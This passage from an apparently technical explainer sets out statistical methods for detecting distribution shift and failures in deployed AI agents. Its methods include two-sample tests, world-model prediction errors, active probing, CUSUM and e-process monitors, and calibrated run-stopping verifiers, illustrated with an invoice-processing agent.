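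For text and images, the distances usually come from embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that similar items get similar numbers. *ASK-NN* (2026), which proposes a test based on each record's nearest neighbours, warns that embeddings of successive tokens depend strongly on one another, whereas standard tests assume independent observations. Computing one embedding per trajectory and shuffling whole trajectories is therefore safer.

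In a classifier test, the team labels the reference records 0 and the new ones 1, trains a classifier on half of each set and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 50%. With 100 held-out records of each kind, chance alone would produce 113 or more correct answers out of 200 less than 5% of the time, so an accuracy of 57% is evidence of a shift. The same method can compare real records with simulated ones, and a later section describes work in which OpenAI did this.

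The classifier also shows which new records look least like the old ones, so reviewers can read those first. But it will use any clue to a record's age, including a date in an email footer, so the team has to remove such clues beforehand.

### How well the tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of these methods. The researchers changed images of handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5% significance level. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that four of the methods detected.

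| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the output probabilities of an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction, which surprised the researchers. The size of the change mattered more than the choice of test. The best method detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. It also detected a shift between the original training and test sets of digit images, which were supposed to have been split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which was a real but harmless difference.

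Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate harm with few labels. Reviewers label the images that the classifier test most confidently identifies as new, then check how often the original model classifies them correctly. For the invoice agent, reviewers could check the 50 most unfamiliar trajectories instead of a random sample of 500.

Later comparisons have not produced a consistent ranking. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) cites a benchmark on medical images in which MMD was less accurate than both the classifier test and tests on a model's outputs. The paper still leaves out the classifier test, because training a new classifier for every batch is impractical in continuous monitoring.

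MMD did much better in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), where Pullu, Arslan and colleagues inserted artificial changes into 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Exact MMD compares every pair of records, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of records. Their version approximates the kernel with 200 random features, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of records. When the changes were strong, it had a true positive rate of 80.4% and a false positive rate of 3.2%.

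The KS tests always raised an alarm, even when nothing had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that behave like identifiers, combined with differences in how the reference and current data were sampled. Invoice numbers could cause a similar problem, since this month's are always higher than last month's. MMD was unreliable when the change affected at most 0.57% of rows. The tenfold rise in fraud in the earlier example changes only 0.9% of records, so a general test could easily miss it.

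Very large batches, by contrast, cause alarms about trivial differences, as they do in predictive checks. One of DataEval's tests therefore treats any batch of more than 75 records as if it had 75, so an average has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations before the test raises an alarm.

### Prompts and tool choices

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found large shifts in the prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured shift with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is lower when two sets of texts overlap less. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different regions. They also trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head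 comparisons with models trained on data from the new setting. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and a loss means only that it preferred the other model's answer, not that the losing answer was bad.

An agent's actions may be a better basis for comparison than its text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a provider has secretly replaced the model behind an API. It uses 20 test situations, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and runs each situation 50 times. The kernel is 1 if two runs choose the same tool in the same situation and 0 otherwise, which reduces MMD² to the squared distance between two tables of tool-choice frequencies.

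The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarm when it compared each of the 36 models with itself. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's request) caused false alarms in 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two tests based on text. The instructions changed the wording of the answers but rarely the choice of tool. Tool choice is therefore a good feature for identifying the model, but it would work poorly for detecting a change in what the agent writes to suppliers.

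### Prediction error

Two-sample tests on whole records respond to a new mix of invoices as well as to a broken tool. A world model can partly separate the two because it predicts each observation from what the agent has already seen and done, which is the factor p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) in the probability of a trajectory. The discrepancy is the gap between the prediction and the observation. If the model predicts that a supplier has about three unpaid invoices and the accounting system returns 40, the error is large even if the supplier and the request are ordinary.

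Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tried this with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model and an agent together. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but here it kept running and predicted the next n = 16 steps at every moment. Once those steps had passed, the error was

eₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ | x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ |

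where x̂ is the prediction and x the observation. In one simulation, a walking figure kept the smoothed error at or below 2 until the experimenters raised gravity by 50%. It then fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, which produced a clear peak in the error that disappeared once the quadcopter had regained its balance.

A third experiment shows how hard it is to set a threshold. While a simulated robot arm held a ball in place, the prediction error was about 0.4, and it rose to about 1.0 after the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of the arm's elbow. But the error had already peaked at about 1.5 when the arm picked up the ball, which was a normal part of the task. Any fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would therefore have raised a false alarm during the pick-up. Noise in the average error hid some other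 changes, though they were often visible in individual variables such as the speed of one joint. Domberg and Schildbach show individual runs and don't report false alarm rates.

### Setting the threshold

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to set the threshold from normal runs alone. They smooth the error (or the world model's uncertainty) over time and record its maximum in each run. The threshold is the value that this maximum exceeds in only a share α of normal runs. This limits the false alarm probability per run to α if new normal runs are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Taking one maximum per run also avoids the problem that successive moments within a run are related.

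*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest of the maxima from 19 successful runs, the smallest number that works at the 5% level. A twentieth normal run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/20. But that probability is an average over possible sets of 19 runs, and a team has only one set. The true false alarm rate for that set exceeds 10% if all 19 runs fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

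Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or new operators can make the threshold wrong. An alarm caused by harmless wear is false if the purpose is to detect failures, but correct if the purpose is to detect any departure from the assessed conditions. The team needs to decide which purpose it has before it counts false alarms.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid a tuned threshold. Their detector uses the world model's internal state z, the history h and the current image x, and raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

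KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures how much the image changes the state the model predicted from the history. The right side measures how much the image helps predict the state when the history is missing. In a familiar environment, a well-trained model satisfies the inequality. After the environment changes, the left side tends to rise and the right side tends to fall.

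The detector's false alarm rate was at most 1% in unchanged video games and simulated robot tasks, while an older method's averaged around 30%. The detector immediately detected when cars in the game Freeway became invisible, but took about 50 steps to detect that a boxer had lost the use of one arm. When the experimenters changed the damping of a four-legged robot's joints, the detector's score separated normal from changed conditions barely better than chance. On one balancing task, the older method reacted within about 6 steps instead of 50, but its false alarm rate there was as high as 68%.

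### Large and small errors

A large prediction error can have several causes. The environment may have changed, or the agent may have entered a situation that was always possible but rare in training. Zollicoffer and colleagues found the second case in a grid world with a door. An agent that always started on the left had rarely seen the door from the other side, so the detector flagged that view as new. When they trained the agent from both sides, detection accuracy rose from 49% to 91%. The world model may also have been wrong from the start. The quadcopter's vertical speed never matched the predictions, probably because the real machine climbed more slowly than the simulated one. Even an accurate model will make large errors when predicting events that are truly random.

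A small prediction error doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. The average error over many variables can be small even when the error in one of them is serious, and an outcome can be both predictable and bad. For example, if the accounting system returns "accepted" for every payment, including payments to a fraudster's account, a world model that predicts "accepted" is always right. A world model that keeps learning after release may also adapt to a gradual change before the error becomes large.

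### Changes that ordinary behaviour can't reveal

All these methods are passive, meaning they use only the records that the agent's normal work produces. Suppose the invoice agent can cancel a scheduled payment but never does so in its current job, and an update breaks the cancel function. The response to a cancellation affects a trajectory's probability only if the agent requests one, so every possible log has exactly the same probability before and after the update.

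Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. As with the lowered signature limit, passive data cannot reveal it. The problem appears only when the agent gets a new task that needs the broken function. If the agent already uses the function, but rarely, the fault can still take weeks to appear. For example, if the agent handles 500 invoices a week and cancels one payment per 1,000 invoices, a fault that affects half of all cancellations takes four weeks on average to cause its first failure.

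Active detection means taking actions to learn whether something has changed. "Diagnose, Recover, Certify" uses a library of short test movements for a robot, each of which exercises one motor or joint. For each movement, a model predicts the normal response and the response with a fault. The method subtracts the predicted normal response from the observed one, measures how far the remainder points in the direction of the predicted fault, and updates the probability that each part is faulty. It then chooses the next movement with the greatest expected reduction in risk per unit of cost.

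In simulated robots, this method detected 76% of faults, compared with 34% for randomly chosen movements. In a separate experiment, the detection rate rose from 20% after two tests to 48% after four. Results also varied by robot. On a simulated humanoid, the method detected only 17% of faults, while a competing method detected 24%.

After locating a fault, the method estimates how much strength the part has left, corrects the commands and calculates a lower bound on the robot's performance in each possible future task. If the bound is too low, the robot uses a fallback. When the method used two additional runs to measure the fault, the robot performed below the bound in 15% of cases. The method assumes that at most one part has changed and that developers have calibrated its fault predictions, which is easier for a robot with a known set of motors than for an office agent.

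### Probing episodes in DARLING

Agents that keep learning have a similar problem, because a good learner soon stops choosing actions that seem inferior and won't notice if one of them improves. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, address this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. DARLING is a wrapper for existing learning algorithms that keeps detection separate from learning:

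1. In ordinary episodes, the agent acts and learns as usual.
2. Once every ⌈1/α⌉ episodes, DARLING runs a probing episode, in which it chooses every action at random.
3. It stores the rewards and next states separately for each combination of state, action and step. The learner never receives these data.
4. A statistical test checks each series for a change in its mean. For next states, the series consists of ones and zeros that record whether a particular state followed.
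5. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING restarts the learner and clears the stored series. Whether to discard old data in this way is a matter for the later section on revision.

The guarantee requires that random actions reach every state at every step with probability at least p. With A possible actions, a probing episode adds to a given series with probability at least p/A. If a fraction α of episodes are probes, collecting n observations takes roughly An/(pα) episodes. With 4 actions, p = 0.05, a probe every 20th episode and a test that requires 50 observations, this can take as long as 80,000 episodes. The theory also assumes that changes are far enough apart to collect enough data for the test between them.

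More frequent probing shortens the wait but gives up more reward. Gerogiannis and colleagues measure the cost as regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for each episode. They prove that with S states, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, no algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than √(SAH³NT). DARLING matches this apart from logarithmic factors if the probing rate after the (k − 1)th restart is

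αₖ = √(kSAH) / (2√T (log T)²)

For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 50,000 episodes, the formula gives an initial rate of one probe in about 2,600 episodes. Without restarts, there are only 20 probes in total, so probing directly affects very few episodes, but detection can be very slow.

In ten simulated benchmarks, DARLING earned more reward than all competing methods when changes were abrupt. Its main rival, MASTER, would have needed more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm. DARLING's computation took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the simpler tasks. The hardest setting had up to 659 changes in 50,000 episodes, or about one every 76. At that rate, a task of the size above would change about 34 times between the first two probes. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate their theory's assumptions. They report total reward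 rather than the number of changes detected, so the results don't show how much the probes contributed.

Regret also leaves out consequences that matter outside a simulation. An invoice agent that chose actions at random would pay invoices at random, so its probes would have to be harmless or reversible. It could look up a supplier whose unpaid invoices the team already knows, or schedule and cancel a one-cent payment between the company's own accounts. Wang and colleagues' test situations are probes of this kind for the underlying model, and each check takes 1,000 requests.

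Probes with known answers need no grader, and a single one reveals a fault that occurs every time. Intermittent faults take longer to detect. If a fault affects 5% of lookups, ten probes a day have a 40% chance of encountering it on the first day and a 79% chance within three days. The probes also have to take the same route as real requests, because a lookup in a test copy of the accounting system provides no evidence about an update to the live one.

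## Monitoring continuously without accumulating false alarms

Prediction errors and probes give a team new results every day, and the team will want to check them as they arrive. The tests described so far don't account for repeated checking. If the team runs a 5% test daily on each day's new data, the probability of at least one false alarm within n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 95% after two months.

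Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't stop it. An average keeps fluctuating as data arrive, and sooner or later it strays beyond any fixed number of standard errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes and recalculated a standard lower confidence bound with a 10% error level as each sequence grew to 1,000 observations. The bound had the right error rate at any single sample size chosen in advance, but the share of sequences in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%. In Li's experiment with a rolling 5% test, 16 of the 60 apparent detections of a changed grader came before the change.

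A team could instead divide the 5% among all future tests. If test number i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares add up to 1, and the total false alarm probability stays at or below 5%. But the tenth test then has a significance level of only 0.03%, and the hundredth 0.0003%. This wastes power because the correction doesn't account for the data that successive tests share.

### Average run length and detection delay

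Statisticians have studied this problem since the middle of the twentieth century, at first for quality control in factories. They usually accept that a monitor running forever will eventually raise a false alarm. They try to keep the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, long while detecting real changes quickly, even when a change comes at the worst moment. For an agent that handles 500 invoices a week, an average run length of 10,000 invoices means a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

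The best-known procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Let p₀ be the distribution of the data before the change and p₁ the distribution after it. CUSUM starts at M₀ = 0, updates a statistic with each observation xₙ, and raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold:

Mₙ = [p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)] × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

The ratio is above 1 when the new observation is more likely after the change than before it. (Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum in the name.) The maximum discards old evidence that nothing had changed, so a year of good results doesn't delay the response to a bad week.

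*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes in its review of earlier work that, if both distributions are known, no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. But a team seldom knows either distribution exactly, and it doesn't know in advance how the agent will get worse.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

E-processes need weaker assumptions. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains them with a sceptic who bets against the null hypothesis. The sceptic starts with one euro and repeatedly stakes it on the next observation, on terms that let no strategy make money on average if the null hypothesis is true. The sceptic's wealth so far therefore measures the evidence against the null hypothesis.

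Suppose the company has a second agent that answers suppliers' emails, and a person checks every answer. Its assessed failure rate is 2%, and the sceptic bets that the rate is now 6%. Each failure multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 = 0.959. At a true failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower rate the sceptic loses money on average, so the bet tests the claim that the rate is at most 2%.

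Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often the sceptic can get rich by luck. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20 euros. In a fair game, the probability that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches this threshold is at most 5%. If it were higher, the sceptic could stop at 20 euros and expect to finish with more than the one euro they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The bound covers the monitor's whole lifetime, so the team can check the wealth after every run and stop whenever it likes.

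If the true failure rate is 6%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln 0.959 = 0.0267 per run, so it takes roughly 112 runs to reach ln 20 = 3.00. In 112 runs, the agent typically fails about seven times, which brings the wealth to 3⁷ × 0.959¹⁰⁵, or about 27. With only two failures, as expected at the assessed rate, the wealth would be 0.09.

The sceptic's guess of 6% affects the speed of detection but not the false alarm guarantee:

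| True failure rate | Average growth of log wealth per run | Runs to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.019 | usually never |
| 4% | 0.004 | about 760 |
| 6% | 0.027 | about 112 |
| 10% | 0.072 | about 41 |

Below a true rate of about 3.7%, the wealth shrinks on average, and the monitor will probably miss the increase. The sceptic can hedge by dividing the euro equally among bets on 3%, 6% and 12%. The average of several e-processes is an e-process, so the threshold stays at 20. If only the 6% bet pays off, it has to multiply its stake by 60, which takes about 153 runs. The number of bets a monitor needs depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new distributions, according to the survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022).

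The sceptic can also change the stake between bets. The bet above has the form 1 + λ(x − 0.02), where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is about 2.04. The sceptic may use any λ that keeps the wealth from becoming negative, but must choose it before seeing x. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that learns λ from past observations. They also describe a random draw for a team that has to stop early. If the wealth is 8 when the budget runs out, the team may reject the null hypothesis with probability 8/20, but it can make this draw only once and must not collect more data afterwards.

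### A change after a long quiet period

If the email agent's failure rate rises only after 1,000 normal runs, the sceptic's wealth will typically have shrunk to about six billionths of a euro by then. At a failure rate of 6%, it then takes roughly 820 more runs to reach 20 euros, instead of the 112 it would take starting from one euro.

An e-detector solves this by starting a new game at every run. In one version, the sceptic adds a fresh euro each time, and the monitor tracks the total wealth in all the games:

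Mₙ = [p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)] × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, another classical procedure. After n runs the sceptic has paid in n euros, so under the null hypothesis the expected total is at most n. At a stopping time τ that depends on the data, the expected total is at most the expected value of τ. A monitor that stops only when the total reaches 10,000 therefore has an average run length of at least 10,000 under the null hypothesis. The same guarantee applies to CUSUM, because it tracks the wealth in the most successful game, which never exceeds the total.

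A detector that restarts forever loses the lifetime guarantee, because it will eventually raise a false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, keeps that guarantee by dividing one euro among all possible starting times. The game that starts at run τ receives 1/(τ(τ + 1)) euros, so the first run gets half a euro, the second a sixth, and each later run less. The table applies the three approaches to a rise from 2% to 6%.

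| | One game, threshold 20 | One euro divided among starting times, threshold 20 | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm guarantee | at most 5%, ever | at most 5%, ever | average run length of at least 10,000 |
| Delay if the change comes at once | 110 runs | 140 runs | 340 runs |
| Delay after 1,000 quiet runs | 820 runs | 630 runs | 340 runs |
| Delay after 10,000 quiet runs | 7,200 runs | 800 runs | 340 runs |

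A team that expects to run an agent for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm should restart. If the team knows the old distribution, it can also improve on the general threshold. With independent runs and an old rate of exactly 2%, a CUSUM threshold of about 130 gives the same average run length and roughly halves the detection delay.

Shin and colleagues show how to manage without that knowledge, using the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that its average was initially −1 or lower. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

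### Testing for harm instead of change

Many changes are harmless, as the Polish invoices showed. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the expected loss, or risk, has risen by more than a tolerance ε. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound U on the risk under the assessed conditions, from labelled assessment data.
2. After each new labelled observation, calculate a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the risk in deployment. This bound must hold at all times simultaneously, which the betting argument makes possible.
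3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If U and the sequence of lower bounds each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires a bounded loss, such as 0 for a correct invoice and 1 for a failure. The money lost per invoice has no natural limit and may even have infinite variance, a problem the next section addresses.

The choice of bound matters a lot for rare failures. Suppose the invoice agent failed on 20 of its 2,000 test invoices. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives an upper bound of 4.0% on its failure rate, while an exact binomial bound gives 1.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the lower bound in deployment has to pass 5.0% to trigger an alarm if we use Hoeffding's inequality, but only 2.5% if we use the exact bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that they needed fewer observations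 to detect harmful shifts when they used bounds that adapt to the variance.

They also tested an image classifier on handwritten digits distorted in several ways, using a tolerance of ten percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In a second experiment, they added three densities of fog to photographs and monitored how often a set of suggested labels included the correct one. Only the densest fog consistently caused a significant decline.

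A team can test the average risk since deployment even if the risk drifts over time, but a long period of low risk can then hide a recent rise. To avoid this, the team can start a new test at each observation. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average number of observations before a false alarm (the average run length) is at least 1/δ. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 observations, so each test needs a much smaller δ.

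### Stopping a single run before it fails

The monitors above combine evidence from many runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within one run, to stop an agent that is heading for a wrong answer. After each step, another model, the verifier, scores the agent's progress. The verifier can be a general language model or one trained to judge individual steps. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. The test statistic is the probability of the scores so far in failing runs, divided by their probability in successful runs.

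Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so E-valuator estimates the ratio at each step with a simple classifier trained on labelled runs. Because Ville's threshold of 1/α is valid only for the exact ratio, E-valuator sets its threshold from the highest values in a separate calibration set of successful runs, much as Ward and colleagues did with prediction errors. To limit false alarms to 5% in total, it allows 4.5% for the alarms and 0.5% for an unlucky calibration set. This requires at least 116 successful runs in the calibration set, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm.

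Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six datasets of mathematical problems and questions, with two tool-using agents and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they compared four methods at a permitted false alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
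| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score without calibration | 60% | 84% |

Few teams would accept a 40% false alarm rate in production, but the comparison shows why calibration matters. On the MATH dataset, stopping doubtful runs saved 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, question whether estimating the ratio is worth the effort. They calibrated a single threshold on the verifier's score and compared it with E-valuator on solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model wrote for MATH problems. With Ville's threshold, E-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% false alarm limits on the Mistral model. The single threshold had competitive power and flagged wrong solutions earlier, after about half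 the steps. However, they averaged the delay only over the failures that each monitor detected, so a monitor that also detects difficult cases late in a run can look slower.

The quality of the score mattered more than the statistical method. At a permitted false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors detected over 90% of wrong solutions when they used a specialised verifier and about half when they used the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation.

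These guarantees apply to each run separately. With 500 invoices a week, a 5% false alarm rate could mean about 25 unnecessary interruptions. The guarantees also depend on new runs resembling the calibration runs, so a distribution shift can invalidate the threshold. E-valuator can stop individual bad runs, but a team still needs a monitor across runs to find out whether the environment has changed.

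### Monitoring calibration

Farran's method, PITMonitor, is for environment models that predict probabilities. It converts each outcome to a PIT value, which is the outcome's position in the distribution the model predicted for it, and ranks that value among all earlier values. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method groups the possible ranks into 100 bins, bets more on bins that have come up often, and divides its initial stake among starting times as described above.

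PITMonitor tests whether the PIT values remain stable, so it doesn't raise an alarm if a model has been miscalibrated in the same way from the start. It does raise one when predictions become better calibrated, so the team has to look at the values to see whether calibration improved or worsened.

In 10,000 simulated data streams, PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others. Its mean delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that at first affected only part of the input space. ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window, did better on this benchmark, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and mean delays of 27, 27 and 115. But ADWIN does not guarantee a limit on its lifetime false alarm rate, and the simulation covered only 2,500 observations before the change. Four other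 detectors raised false alarms in at least 90% of streams with their default settings.

One of those four was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM. Li brought its false alarms under control by calibrating it carefully on streams without a change. When a grader really did become more lenient, the calibrated test detected the change only 8% of the time.

Farran notes that a late change is harder to detect. New PIT values join the ranking as they arrive, so after a while the changed data look normal, and restarting the bets doesn't prevent this. The bets also take longer to adapt after a longer quiet period, so the signal may fade before the evidence is strong enough.

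### Learning what to look for in text and images

A monitor for emails or images needs a feature to track, and a team can't know beforehand which feature will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor choose. Before each new record Xₜ, the bettor uses past records to propose a function fₜ that should be higher after the change than before it. The gain or loss is the function's value on the new record minus its average over m calibration records Zᵢ from before the change:

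rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − (1/m) Σᵢ fₜ(Zᵢ)

The monitor then updates Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), with λ small enough that 1 + λrₜ always stays positive. The bettor must never have access to the calibration records, because it could exploit their random quirks and win even when the distribution has not changed.

One bettor trained a classifier on embeddings. Another used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. When the researchers raised the share of reviews mentioning the atmosphere from 52% to 88%, the second bettor detected the change fastest and usually identified it correctly. A fixed monitor that was given the topic in advance was slower because its short sample text matched the real reviews poorly in embedding space.

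They also monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from 60 days before and after a known model update. The embedding bettor, alone or combined with the question-based bettor, detected this broad change fastest. The question-based bettor alone was slower but gave more useful explanations. For example, it found that doctors had to restructure the drafts and remove unnecessary content less often after the update, which matched what the rheumatologists reported.

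The average run length guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration records. Zhou and colleagues found 30 sufficient in their experiments, but with 30 records, the estimated frequency of a feature found in half of them has a standard error of nine percentage points. A larger calibration set would be safer for a stream that runs for years.

### Missing and delayed labels

Tests for harm require labels showing which runs failed. Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate the test unless the delay depends on the outcome. For example, suppliers may complain about a wrong payment within days, while the team counts an invoice as correct only after 60 days without a complaint. The first labels to arrive will then include far too many failures. Waiting 60 days before using any invoice's label removes this bias.

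If reviewers can check only some invoices, a random sample is enough. If they check one in five, they need about 560 runs to get the 112 labelled runs in the earlier example. The sampling rate can also rise as evidence accumulates. Li raises it from a low minimum towards 100% as the wealth approaches the threshold. The guarantee still holds because the rate depends only on past wealth. In simulations where a strong but expensive AI grader supplied the labels, this approach detected a decline at 21% to 28% of the cost of grading everything, though it took longer.

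The same experiments showed that it helps to run separate e-processes for separate groups. When quality declined mildly on only one topic, a single e-process for all topics never detected the decline at any sampling rate tested, while separate e-processes did. For the invoice agent, handwritten invoices would be an obvious group to monitor separately.

A cheap AI grader can label the remaining runs if people check some of its work. Zhang and colleagues estimate the risk by taking the grader's average label on the unreviewed runs and adding the average of the human label minus the grader's label on the reviewed runs. Suppose the grader marks 3% of the unreviewed invoices as failures. Among 50 reviewed invoices, it marks two as failures and people mark one. The estimate is 3% + (2% − 4%) = 1%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, so the false alarm guarantee still holds if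 the grader drifts. A poor grader only widens the bounds and delays the alarm.

Monitoring a deployed agent without any human labels requires an assumption about the failures that go unobserved. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley et al., 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors, and uses labelled data to choose a cut-off above which an error is probably large. In deployment, it monitors the share of inputs above the cut-off. Its false alarm guarantee assumes that flagged but harmless inputs don't become more common. If Polish invoices become more common and the error model wrongly predicts large errors on them, this assumption fails and the monitor may raise a false alarm.

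The error models in the main experiments explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but they ranked inputs well enough to be useful. For artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. For real differences between US states and years in census data, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected only 1% of harmful shifts in the census data.

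This method, like others that use only inputs, would miss the lowered signature limit. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* instead assumes that each type of invoice looks the same as before. A rise in fraud then changes the mix of inputs in a predictable way, but a gang with a new style of invoice would violate the assumption.

For agents, label-free signals that detect artificial faults can also miss real ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on healthy runs, using embeddings, token uncertainty and data about the agent's actions. On failures that occurred naturally, the monitors detected one of three fabricated results, and without recalibration they ranked the failures no better than chance. A simple check of whether the agent had completed its task detected all seven runs that had silently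 stopped early. The samples are small, but they support using exact checks where these exist. Dubey also recommends recalculating a reported total from the tool results the agent received, which requires no threshold.

### Dependent runs and adaptive choices

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the records of a deployed language model are rarely exchangeable, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and providers update models. Only some of the guarantees above hold without exchangeability.

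In the email example, an e-process requires the probability of failure in the next run, given everything that has happened so far, to be at most 2%. The runs don't have to be independent. The sceptic may change the stakes, the team may stop at any time, and, as Shin and colleagues point out, even the time of the change may depend on earlier data. An e-detector's guarantee on average run length holds under the same condition.

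A long-run average of 2% doesn't guarantee this condition. Suppose the assessed environment has occasional outages in which dozens of runs fail in a row. Once an outage has begun, the next run is almost certain to fail, and three consecutive failures raise the wealth from 1 to 27. The monitor then raises an alarm even though the environment is behaving as assessed. The team could instead bet once a day on the share of failed runs. This is valid if the expected share, given the previous days, is at most 2%, but it produces evidence more slowly.

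Methods based on ranks or calibration sets are more fragile. PITMonitor assumes independent values from one fixed distribution, and monitoring-by-betting assumes independent records. E-valuator allows dependence within a run but requires successful runs to have the same distribution in calibration and deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk bounds allow the distribution to drift but assume independent observations.

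A monitor must account for adaptive selection of runs for review. Reviewers who check half of the doubtful invoices and 5% of the ordinary ones will see a higher failure rate than the true one. Chugg and colleagues correct for known selection probabilities by weighting, which would count each doubtful invoice twice and each ordinary one 20 times. The large weights force the sceptic to bet more cautiously. If the agent decides which invoices reach a reviewer, the probabilities are usually unknown, which makes this correction impossible.

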